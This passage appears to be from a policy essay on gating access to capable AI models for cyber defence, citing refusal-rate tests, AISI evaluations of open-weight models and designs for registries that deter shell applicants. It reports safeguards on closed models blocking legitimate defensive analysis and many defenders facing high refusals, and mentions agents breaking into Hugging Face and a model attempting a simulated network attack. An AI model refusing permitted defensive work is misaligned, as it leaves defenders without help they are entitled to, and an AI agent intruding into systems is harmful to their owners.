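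There is good evidence that safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models. Safeguards on models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the analysis as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders had experienced high refusal rates.

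Approval doesn't always solve this. In August 2026 OpenAI divided Daybreak into a Blue tier, which removes some safeguards from its general models, and a Red tier with models trained for security work. It then tested how often the models would answer advanced requests, such as how to chain several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

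| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

A defender who passed the check for Blue gained almost nothing on these requests. OpenAI's own test concentrates on the riskiest work, so it does not show how useful Blue is for ordinary tasks such as reviewing code. Justicz found the Ubuntu flaw through Blue, though he thought OpenAI later made Blue less useful.

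The main reply is that open-weight models are still behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download a similarly capable model without safeguards.

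AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. In a test with 41 browser vulnerabilities, it never managed to run code of its choice, whereas the best models did so for 20 on average. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

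These results support gates on the most capable models, since an attacker without access to them has to use a weaker open-weight model. They also support part of the critics' case. The testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models, as a developer might for an approved customer. A defender without approval has those safeguards on, and for some tasks would get more help from a weaker model because the stronger one refuses.

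The gap therefore helps defenders more the sooner they get access. If open-weight models are five months behind and approval takes two weeks, defenders have about four and a half months with better tools than attackers who rely on open-weight models. If approval takes three months, they have two months. Nobody has measured how many attacks the gates have prevented or how many succeeded because a defender could not get help. A gate on compute would do little here, because one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

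### Eight ways to design a gate

A registry can also reduce errors by making nominal entities less useful, so that fewer people create them. The four motives for creating one are to multiply an allowance, stay under a threshold, hide an owner and claim a favoured category. The table's burden ratings are rough judgements, since no registry has tried all these designs on comparable applicants.

| Design | Gain from another entity | Burden on others | Motive it weakens | Motive it leaves intact | Main side effect |
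|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count people | None without another person | Medium | Multiplying an allowance | Hiding an owner | More identity data to protect |
| Count corporate groups | None if the registry knows the owners | High | Multiplying an allowance; staying under a threshold | Hiding an owner | Independent start-ups with the same investor share a limit |
| Allocate by verified use | None if the registry can recognise real use | Medium to high | Multiplying an allowance | Hiding an owner | Customers run pointless work to keep their share |
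| Small first allowances that grow | One small allowance | Low for small users, high for large new ones | Hiding an owner to get a large amount quickly | Multiplying an allowance | Older accounts become worth buying |
| Refundable deposits | Smaller, depending on the deposit | Medium | Multiplying an allowance | Hiding a wealthy owner | Applicants with little cash drop out |
| Personal liability | Unchanged, but a named person risks punishment | Low in paperwork, high in risk | Claiming a favoured category | Hiding an owner abroad | Honest people refuse to sign |
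| Hosted access without export of outputs or weights | Access, but little to take away | High for companies that sell products | Hiding an owner | Multiplying an allowance | Customers depend on the provider |
| No gate below a given capability | None below the line | None below the line | Claiming a favoured category for ordinary models | Hiding an owner to get the best models | Less warning of misuse below the line |

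The H-1B lottery became much harder to manipulate when it started selecting workers instead of registrations. An AI supplier could similarly give each researcher an allowance to use at only one organisation at a time, so that registering a second company with the same researchers would gain nothing. However, the supplier would need identity data from every researcher rather than from one representative, which would worsen the privacy problem.

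A registry that counts each corporate group as one applicant needs to check fewer passports but more ownership records. It can also treat independent companies as one. If an investment fund owned 51 percent of eight unrelated start-ups, a strict rule would make all eight share a single allowance. The registry could make an exception for companies that operate independently, but it would then have to examine who controls each one.

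**Allocating by use.** A cloud provider could base each customer's share on the work it does. Splitting a project between two companies would not increase their total share, as in the earlier calculation with verified need. But if the provider measured work by last month's chip-hours, a customer expecting a quiet month could run meaningless calculations to protect its share, and a new customer would have no past use to count. Reviewing projects instead would address both problems, though it would take reviewers' time and require customers to disclose their plans.

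**Starting small.** Suppose a provider gives each new customer 100 chips and doubles the limit every month. A front company that wants 800 chips has to wait until its fourth month, and so does a genuine start-up with the money to use them at once. A customer that never needs more than 100 chips loses nothing, and the provider can save its most expensive checks for those that ask for more. As with a probation period, the limit has to cover linked applicants jointly.

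**Deposits.** A deposit works like a fine collected in advance, so the registry can penalize a shell company that has no other assets. The registry returns the deposit when an honest customer leaves. In the earlier model of exposure, each entity has an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, and one discovery closes them all. If the splitter also loses every deposit, splitting stops being worthwhile when the deposit is about 4.1 times the value of an allowance. For an allowance worth $10,000, the deposit would be about $41,000 per applicant, and an honest applicant would lose about $2,100 a year in interest at 5 percent.

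If the chance of discovery rises to 20 percent, a deposit of about $3,900 is enough, and the interest falls below $200. Better detection makes deposits cheaper for honest applicants, as long as the registry rarely confiscates one by mistake. A state-backed developer that badly wants the compute could treat the deposit as part of the price.

Requiring an officer to certify a company's purpose and ownership exposes that person to a penalty for false statements, even where the company itself may risk little. This should discourage people from claiming to run a start-up or security team that does not exist. It has less effect if the officer is a poorly paid nominee or lives in a country that will not enforce the penalty.

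The Global Network Initiative warned that the 2024 Commerce proposal might also make designated senior managers at cloud providers liable for failures to comply. Such managers would have a strong reason to refuse doubtful customers, because they could face punishment for admitting a front but probably not for turning away an honest start-up.

A provider could keep the results on its own system by letting customers train or use a model there without being able to download the weights or copy outputs in bulk. A front company would then have less to pass to its principal, and closing the account would cut off both. The principal might still log in through the front company's account and read the answers on a screen, so the provider would have to watch for unusual users.

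This would suit a researcher who only needs to publish a few results, but not a company whose product sends thousands of answers to its own customers. The provider's customers would also lose benefits that AISI attributes to open-weight models, such as private hosting and a model that the provider cannot change or withdraw.

Suppose the registry in the opening example leaves ordinary models open to everyone and checks only the 1,000 applicants that want its most capable model, including 160 of the 200 nominal entities. The same check would catch 144 nominal entities and wrongly flag 42 genuine applicants. About 77 percent of the flags would be correct, compared with 27 percent before. The other 40 nominal entities would get ordinary models without a check, but they would no longer have a reason to register as something they are not, because anyone could get those models.

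The 12-million limit in the November 2026 chip rule is a floor of this kind, but it is based on quantity, so suppliers still have to ask who a data centre's customers are. A threshold based on a model's capability could spare customers those questions, since the provider knows which model each customer uses.

Providers can supervise customers below the threshold without checking their identities. The Commerce proposal would have let providers avoid the identity rules if they ran approved programmes to deter abuse. IST, a security think tank, began studying how providers could set up such programmes, including jointly. A provider could watch for coordinated accounts or attacks and ask for identification only when it found them.

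A capability threshold would also need regular revision. If open-weight models match a closed model within four to seven months, anyone who can run one will soon have the same capability without passing the closed model's identity check. The provider could then require the check only for its newer models and let independent researchers use the older one without registering a company.
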